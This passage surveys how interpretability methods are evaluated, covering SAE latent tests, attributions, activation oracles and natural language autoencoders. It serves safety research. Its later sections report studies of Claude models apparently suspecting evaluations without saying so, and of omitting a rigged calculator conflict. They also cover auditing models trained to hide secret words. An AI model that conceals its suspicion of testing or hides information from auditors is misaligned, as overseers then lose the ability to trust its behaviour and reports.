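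Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the firing passages came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.85. They also tried a score that needs much less compute, which checks whether firing passages cluster together in a small text-embedding model, but it correlated far less with the human results (0.48).

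A variant of the intruder test supports the criticism about weak activations. All five passages activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, the odd one out could only be found by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but it found a strong example among weak ones only around 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger activations just mean more of the same thing.

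An intruder test shows whether the passages that activate a latent have something in common. It doesn't show how many similar passages fail to activate the latent, which is a matter of sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity difficult to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. They did a basic check with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent.

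Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to do this for thousands of latents. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on text similar to the examples that already make it fire, and estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the latent fires: the 10 strongest, and 5 others drawn with a preference for strong activations.
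2. Give them to a language model, without a label, and have it write 10 new passages of the same kind.
3. Run the original model and the SAE on the new passages.
4. Calculate the share on which the latent fires.

The "stop" latent illustrates why they left out the label. If a language model wrote sentences from the label "stop", the latent would not fire on most of them and would seem insensitive, even though the only problem is the label. If the model were instead given examples that all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", it should write similar sentences, and the latent should fire on them. In early experiments, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the latents fire less often.

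Tian and colleagues tested latents from an SAE with about a million latents, the largest in one part of the Gemma Scope collection. Most were sensitive, but some with excellent labels were not. Of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Their label scores would not identify them.

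The new passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues did a blind check of 62 that had failed to make a latent fire. Human raters called 79% of them indistinguishable from the original examples, close to the 83% for passages that did make the latent fire. The check was fairly small, and at least one of the researchers helped with the rating, but the result suggests that bad imitations probably don't explain most of the failures.

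Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. The sparsity penalty can keep a general "maths" latent from firing when a more specific "algebra" latent fires. Someone reading the "maths" latent's strongest examples would not learn that it fails to fire on algebra.

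These figures cover only fairly common latents that still fire when most of the surrounding text is removed. That requirement excluded 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs and 51% in the smaller ones, so the sensitivity of most latents in the largest SAEs is unknown.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

Everything so far concerns when a latent fires. A latent that fires only on errors in code might still affect many other things when researchers change it. Templeton and colleagues found that amplifying their code-error latent made Claude report an error in a correct program, while suppressing it made Claude predict the output a faulty program would give without the bug. These effects fit the label, but the demonstrations don't measure side effects.

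*RAVEL* (2024) scores both. Its cause score is the share of edits that change the chosen fact as intended, and its isolation score is the share that leave other facts unchanged. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests that applies RAVEL to SAEs, averages the two scores with equal weights. The Paris and Tokyo edit described earlier would count toward the cause score if the country changed as intended, and toward the isolation score if the language stayed the same.

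On this scale, an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, because its cause score is 0 and its isolation score is 1. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo also scores 0.5, because the country and the language both change. When Korznikov and colleagues froze an SAE's directions at random values, it scored 0.55, barely better than doing nothing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72, a little under halfway from 0.5 to a perfect score of 1.

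A perfect score may not be possible. *RAVEL* points out that a model may not store two facts separately, so no edit could change one without changing the other. SAEBench also scores a group of latents that it selects by training, so a high score doesn't mean that any single latent stands for "country". Benchmark scores are also noisy, which makes small differences between SAEs hard to interpret.

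RAVEL's swaps are less open to the objection that interventions create unnatural states, because every replacement value comes from a real input. In contrast, Templeton and colleagues made Claude identify itself as the bridge by setting the bridge latent to ten times its highest natural value. Even so, a mixture of Paris and Tokyo values in RAVEL may be unlike anything the model normally computes.

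Latents with large effects don't necessarily have clear labels. Delisle and Tan also tested labels for the 100 latents in each SAE whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions. In five of the eight models, one of their two label writers scored between 0.47 and 0.57 on these latents, close to guessing, and between 0.72 and 0.81 on random latents. The other label writer did somewhat better on these latents, but still scored higher on random ones.

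The five models have a few very large activation values, which put most of the variation in their activations along a single direction. An SAE tends to build that direction out of several latents, and removing one upsets the balance among the others. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without that direction, labels for the most influential latents scored between 0.72 and 0.76 using the same label writer. The damage from ablating a latent is therefore poor evidence that the latent represents one important concept.

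### Attributions for different outputs

Attributions don't name concepts, but they do claim to explain one output and not another. Suppose that the bank's model now gives probabilities for three outcomes: approving the loan, referring the file to a loan officer, and refusing. A is a steady income and B is a clean repayment record, as before. Each Shapley value compares an applicant who has both with one who has neither:

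| Outcome | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Refer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.075 | −0.175 |
| Refuse | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.425 | −0.025 |

Income matters most for approval and refusal, but the repayment record matters most for referral. A method that ranked income first for all three outcomes would be wrong about referral. Researchers can test for this error by computing attributions for two outputs on the same input and measuring how similar they are.

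Similar attributions for different outputs are sometimes correct. When there are two possible outcomes, such as approve and refuse, their probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The Shapley values for refusal are therefore the values for approval with the signs reversed. The same is true of LIME's coefficients if it uses the same altered copies of the input for both outcomes. A picture that shows only the size of each value would look identical for both. Two outputs can also depend on the same evidence, as when a model uses fur to recognise both cats and dogs.

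The test is therefore most useful on inputs where the evidence for each output is known to be in a different place, such as a photograph with a cat on the left and a dog on the right. An attribution for "dog" that highlights both animals equally is then suspect. Guided Backprop is an obvious candidate for this failure, because its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. To pass, a method has to highlight the animal that matches each output. A large difference between the maps for "cat" and "dog" isn't enough, because random noise would also differ from one output to the next.

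## Accuracy of plain-language descriptions of activations

Researchers can test a latent's single label on thousands of passages, but an activation verbalizer writes a new description for every activation. These descriptions are often several sentences long and make many separate claims, so researchers have to judge accuracy claim by claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not the model uses the information.

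### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle to answer questions about activations by fine-tuning a copy of the target model (the model under study) on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples are questions about instructions in the target's prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it receives.

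The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. At that position, early in the oracle's computation, the software adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling v to the length of h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the software adds (6, 8). The oracle receives the direction of the target's activation, but not its size or the text that produced it.

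Oracle training needs questions with known answers, and these exist for only some of what a model might represent. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, avoids this requirement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer, which writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor R together to minimise the average squared error between h and the rebuilt activation R(z):

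L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

A reconstructor that always returns the average activation has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. If the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor gives an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

Training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model reading them must be "thinking about". The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer samples several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more likely. This raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

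### Why reconstruction doesn't reward truth

The loss compares the original activation with the reconstructed one, so it doesn't measure whether the description is accurate. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "dog" for every activation that represents a cat and "cat" for every activation that represents a dog. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the loss would be unchanged, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong every time.

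Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any one-to-one relabelling of the descriptions leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the reconstructor undoes it. Even the highest FVE therefore cannot guarantee that people can rely on the descriptions.

The first stage of training and a penalty for drifting away from it keep the descriptions in readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the first stage in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. Readable descriptions can still be false. Denamganaï cites an experiment on a small model in which the first stage used deliberately implausible descriptions. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard one, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The standard NLA was also mostly wrong, with only 7.6% of its claims plausible.

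Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions carried information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. But this check can't establish that the descriptions are accurate, because a false claim is still false when paraphrased.

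*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation. "The doctor in the green coat" may pick out the right person in a room even if she is a dentist. Similarly, a few correct details in an NLA's description can identify the activation even if many others are wrong.

### Errors about the input text

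Verbalizers sometimes write false details, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim against the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims was substantial, and it stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

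They found two signs that a claim is more likely to be true:

- **It recurs.** They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Repeated claims were more often true.
- **Reconstruction needs it.** Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. The effect was too noisy to settle individual claims.

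The first sign, recurrence across tokens, is probably less useful than it looks. The theme of a passage stays the same over ten tokens while the details change, so recurrence may mostly separate themes from details. A systematic error, such as a wrong guess about the author, could also recur at every token.

Activation oracles also confabulate, and the question can suggest what they make up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10 percentage points. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The oracles' minimal training probably made both problems worse. An NLA receives no question, so its descriptions can't repeat ideas from one.

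Anyone can find these errors by reading the input text. Verbalizers are attractive because they make claims about the model itself, such as what it plans or suspects, but nobody knows how often those claims are false.

### Testing claims about the model's state

One way to test a claim about a model's state is to edit the description and turn the edit into an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a steering direction:

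h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were incoherent. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus's behaviour, although this did work on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

The experiment supports the description's claim that the model had planned a rhyme, but not the rest of the description, which included a "Foolish poetry!" header that was not in the prompt. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have made that word more likely.

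A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and Opus usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. Steering with this edit produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector, although the edit named no particular answer. This is better evidence that the description matched something the model used. However, small changes to the prompt altered Opus's original behaviour, and that behaviour didn't appear on Anthropic's public interface.

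Other interpretability methods can also corroborate a description. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the calculator. A separate sparse autoencoder analysis found that latents for "ends with 91" fired on the original problem.

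Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions reflect a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned one in its own output. Making the prompts more realistic tended to make such descriptions rarer. This could be because the NLA detects the model's suspicion, but the NLA could also be recovering the prompt from the activation and recognizing the benchmark itself. Steering provides stronger evidence because the prompt stays the same. On all six evaluations they tried, steering the model towards a representation of being tested made the descriptions mention tests more often, and steering away from it made them do so less often.

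### Whether the information comes from the target model

A verbalizer can produce a correct answer in three ways. It can read information the target model has computed or learned. It can recover the input text from the activation and answer from that. Or it can recover only a name or topic and fill in the rest from its own training, since it is also a language model. Only the first gives researchers information they couldn't get by reading the input or prompting a model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call this privileged information and ran several tests for it in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

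One common benchmark tests verbalizers on facts, such as the currency of the United States. A question-answering verbalizer of the same general type as an activation oracle scored 0.64 on average with activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary model also scored 0.64 when given the input text and no activations. For a second model, Ministral 8B, the version without activations did better, at 0.68 against 0.61. Another model was trained to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations, and answering from the rebuilt text again gave an average of about 0.64. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the model's knowledge from one that recovers the input.

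Li and colleagues next tested the verbalizer on invented people, whose details the target model had learned in training but the verbalizer had not. When each person's details fitted what their name suggested, the verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the details among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and with fantasy names and countries it was never right. On the shuffled data, its answers matched the original details better than the ones the target had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

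They also reversed the test by teaching fantasy details to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the answer it had been taught 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains the lowest figure but not the highest.

These results are strong evidence against the benchmarks but weaker evidence against verbalizers in general, because the target model may not have represented a person's favourite drink when it processed the name. In a related test, a probe on the target's activations got only 18% to 38% of the answers right, about the same as the verbalizer.

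Karvonen and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they tested their oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Neither the input nor general knowledge explains this result, because the word was not in the input and the oracle had never been trained on activations from these models.

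NLAs can also find secret words. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of token positions in twelve secret-keeping models, although each NLA was trained only on the original model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and gave the difference to an NLA. This recovered the word for most models. Subtraction is a useful control because it removes much of what the two models' activations share, including information about the prompt.

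Verbalizers can also reveal information that a model represents but reports badly when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost all of the 32 question phrasings, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that the activations contained information that Qwen couldn't otherwise use. But the NLA's first training stage used summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught the NLA to notice such traits. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text, so a stronger model could infer more of this information without the activations.

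### Telling true accounts from similar false ones

A description could contain privileged information and still be too unreliable to check a specific claim. Denamganaï tested this with released NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on about 95 conversations per model. A language model wrote a short, true account of some aspect of each conversation, then produced up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model, acting as the judge, read the NLA's description and picked the account that the description supported.

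The score is the share of false versions that rank below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. A judge can sometimes spot the true account from its wording alone. To correct for this, Denamganaï repeated the test with the description of a different conversation and measured how much the right description helped:

gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

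For Qwen's descriptions, this is (0.615 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or 12%. The table compares this figure with those for two other sources of evidence. In the first column, each false account is a true account of another conversation.

| Evidence | Score against other conversations | Score against altered accounts | Score with the wrong evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
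| NLA description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Activation, read by a linear probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% |

The descriptions showed which conversation they came from, but they barely helped tell true claims from false ones. Gemma's NLA did better, gaining 26%. An activation oracle for Gemma gained 19%, although Denamganaï prompted it only with "Describe this text", which is unlike the questions it was trained on.

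The verbalizer may not be the only reason the descriptions are inaccurate. Each description came from a single activation near the end of the conversation, where details from early in the conversation may be faint or absent. The linear probe also recovered little from that activation. When Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, the probe's gain fell to 5%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

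Denamganaï's other experiment weakens this excuse. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in others the model would have given that answer anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so reading them isn't enough to tell which is which. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could distinguish the cases, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them improved by at most 8%.

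Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, where the misleading hint was a mark beside a wrong option. Their NLA's score stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that activations contain at least some of this information, although the two studies used different models, hints and token positions.

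### Whether an oracle's confidence is reliable

An oracle that is often wrong would still be useful if its users could tell which answers to believe. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence. They used four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters and models trained to hide one of 20 words. Each method had 6,000 trials per oracle:

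- **Answer probability:** the probability that the oracle assigns to the word it wrote.
- **Agreement:** the share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common one.
- **Written number:** the oracle's reply when asked for its confidence from 0 to 100.
- **Fixed labels:** the probability that the oracle assigns to "very high" when it must choose among five confidence labels.
- **Forced choice:** the probability of the top candidate when the oracle must choose from the list of 20 words.

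A good confidence measure has two properties. It should match how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Calibration error measures the average mismatch, and zero is best. It should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The separation score is the chance that a random right answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means that the measure is useless. The ranges below cover the four oracles:

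| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement (standard sampling) | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Fixed labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless for judging whether an answer was right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. In one pair of examples, an oracle gave 100% to both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

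Forced choice improved accuracy as well as confidence. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and were often generic, such as "secret" or "password". When Torrielli and colleagues made the oracle choose from the list, it chose the right word in a third to a half of these cases. Its first answers had evidently left out information it had extracted from the activations. The more confident half of its forced choices were correct at least 90% of the time.

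However, an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such list, so agreement is the safest choice. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune its sampling. Agreement may not work for vaguer questions, such as whether a model intends to deceive, because the study tested only single-word answers and all four oracles came from the same training recipe.

### Attempts to reduce false claims

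Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, made the verbalizer's reading of the activation explicit. They trained a model to rebuild the source text from one activation, then had a separate model answer questions from the rebuilt text alone. They rewarded rebuilt texts that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On short texts, with activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the best version of their method scored 0.62 overall, against 0.49 for the best earlier verbalizer and 0.42 for an activation oracle.

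Users can inspect the rebuilt text to see where a wrong answer came from. But the method is meant to recover the input, which Li and colleagues say is not privileged information. Its output is also often repetitive. In 37% of that version's outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

Bazzani and Mossing instead added a reward for accuracy to NLA training. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the source text and several likely continuations, then rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

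Applying the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations, but its other scores didn't fall meaningfully. The reward applied only to claims that the judge could check against the text or its continuations. Claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalized, so this training doesn't directly make them more accurate.

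## Evaluating explanations when the true one is unknown

Researchers can check a verbalizer's claims about a text by reading the text, but they have no such reference for its claims about what a model suspects or plans. Every explanation method has this problem, because people need the method only when they don't already have the correct explanation to check it against. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that developers use interpretability tools to investigate what models suspect or plan. In its published safety reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used them to look for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so, and mostly hedged about how far to trust the results.

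The true explanation can be unknown for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Sometimes the question has a single correct answer that is hidden, such as whether a model learned a particular secret word in training, and better measurement can help find it. In other cases the question has several equally correct answers. For example, a steady income contributes 0.5 to the loan score by Shapley's formula and 0.62 by LIME's, and no measurement can choose between them until somebody makes the question more precise.

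### Impossibility theorems for attributions

People often read an attribution as advice. If income has a high positive value, they expect that earning more would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for SHAP and some related methods this inference can be no better than guessing. The proof has three premises:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete is another term for Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy: the values add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linear means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its input features, each feature gets the value it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
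- The input feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values further away.
- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size can represent these.

Suppose several models score applicants on income alone, and an applicant earns $60,000 while the baseline applicant earns $20,000. One model's score rises steadily with income, from 0.4 at $20,000 to 0.7 at $60,000, and keeps rising. Another's rises from 0.4 at $20,000 to 0.8 at $50,000, then falls to 0.7 at $60,000 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two applicants' scores, so it is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for both models, although a raise would help the applicant under the first and hurt under the second. A third model could match the first near $60,000 but return 0.9 at $20,000. Its attribution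 would be −0.2, even though the advice to this applicant should be the same as under the first model.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs always exist under their premises. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model has both. Now suppose that someone reads only the attribution and uses a fixed rule to guess whether a raise would help. Let p be the rule's lowest chance of being right among models where it would help, and q its lowest chance among models where it would hurt. Then

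p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves this limit, with ½ + ½, and so does always answering "help", with 1 + 0.

The same goes for a value of zero, which people tend to read as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference to patients' survival. The loan model is a simple counterexample, although the theorem doesn't cover its yes-or-no inputs. For someone with a clean record but no steady income, every Shapley value is zero, yet a steady income would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.9.

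The theorem doesn't apply to SHAP's intended use, which is dividing the gap between a prediction and the baseline among the features. It also doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete, or plain gradients, which reliably predict the effect of a small enough change. Because p and q are worst cases, SHAP could still do well on the models people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and tested whether attributions predicted which direction raised the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel. Spieker and colleagues found better results for SHAP on house prices, with a rank correlation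 of 0.63 between attributions and responses. They used larger datasets of a different kind and shifted features by fixed amounts, so both findings can be right, and a user can't tell in advance which one applies to a new model.

Anyone who can run the model can use a simpler test: change the feature and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten input features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs can establish whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. The test gives no false alarms and catches more than 90% of real effects. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the test can't replace attributions for whole photographs.

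### Attributions depend on what "absent" means

Completeness is defined relative to a baseline, and changing the baseline changes the question that the explanation answers. Bilodeau and colleagues found in their experiments that Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but they saw no way to know the right baseline beforehand.

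Shapley values also depend on how the software fills the gaps left by absent features. The table extends the earlier example, in which A (a steady income) and B (a clean record) always occurred together, to all three loan models that agree on the bank's past applicants. The values are for an applicant with both:

| Model | Gaps filled ignoring the link between A and B | Gaps filled using the link |
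|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.4AB | A 0.25, B 0.10 | A 0.175, B 0.175 |
| 0.2 + 0.7A | A 0.35, B 0 | A 0.175, B 0.175 |
| 0.2 + 0.7B | A 0, B 0.35 | A 0.175, B 0.175 |

In the right-hand column, B gets half the credit even for the model whose formula leaves it out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers that criticize the version that uses the link for this. The criticism is fair if the question is which inputs the formula uses. But if the question is how much an outsider would learn about the applicant's score from each fact, 0.175 is correct for all three models, because knowing either fact reveals the other. An evaluator who scores SHAP against "the true Shapley values" has therefore already chosen one of the two versions.

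### Several mechanisms can fit one network

Looking inside a model may not settle which explanation is true, even though it avoids summarising the model in a few numbers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

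They first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to assign each neuron in a circuit a logical step, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. On average, 536 assignments worked per circuit, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

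Starting from the algorithm didn't settle which explanation was true. For two candidate algorithms, the researchers searched for groups of neurons that could represent each intermediate step. They tested each placement by changing the step in the algorithm, making the matching change to the neurons and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. Interventions rule out many false explanations, but here they left many incompatible ones.

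As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the improvement levelled off after four functions.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to match, whereas a language model's enormous range of tasks might rule out many competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but they also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. I would want a demonstration that fewer explanations fit as models grow before treating a single circuit as the mechanism.

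Several explanations may fit a model equally well, and whether this matters depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and predict the same results. An explanation that predicts the model's outputs and the effects of interventions may be good enough, even if others predict them equally well. It may not be enough for someone who wants to disable a behaviour, because cutting one circuit could leave another that produces the same output.

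A benchmark that grades explanations against one written by an expert can mark a correct alternative wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that such reference explanations can be incomplete or subjective, and that a language model under test may have memorised the published answer or guessed it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) avoids reference answers by estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying that interpretation.

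### Planting the answer in the data

When the true explanation is unknown, researchers can test an explanation method on a case built so that they know the answer. *Would this change your answer?* defends such tests as proxies. Success isn't useful in itself, because the answer was already available, but failure is a bad sign for harder cases. A test is a good proxy only to the extent that it resembles the method's real use.

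The simplest approach is to generate data from a known rule. However, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) warn in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that a model trained on such data can learn the wrong rule, as in the example of the hospital's stamp on an X-ray. They therefore take the correct explanation from the model itself, not from the rule that generated the data.

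Their tabular test has three input features, each on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 when

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

They trained a neural network on these labels, lowered each feature by one step and used the change in the network's output as that feature's true importance. The altered record is always a possible one, so the objection about unnatural inputs doesn't apply. Their image test uses silhouettes of artificial birds, and the training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network has already seen birds without wings. They tested nine methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations.

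The planted truth here depends on which question the test asks. Removing one input at a time from the loan model would make the "true" importances 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, which add up to more than the whole gap. SHAP can't return those numbers because its values must add up to exactly the gap, so a low score on such a test would not mean that it had miscalculated.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be tested by planting a known dictionary of directions in artificial activations. *SynthSAEBench* plants 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 active at a time. Unlike the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, it arranges many of the directions in hierarchies, so that one for "golden retriever" could be active only when the one for "dog" is, and makes some of them tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of directions, because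 real SAEs are probably also too small to represent every feature in their models.

The benchmark scores each latent as a detector of its best-matching direction, using F1, a combined measure of precision and recall that is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common directions. They were trained on the correct answers, which SAEs never get, but their score shows that the information was available. Another design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed best but detected poorly, and its reconstruction improved when the directions overlapped more.

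*SynthSAEBench* describes its benchmark as a lower bound because its synthetic activations really are sums of directions, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument is mostly persuasive, but nobody knows how many directions a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so an SAE could also fail because of a benchmark setting that real models don't share.

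### Building a network around an algorithm

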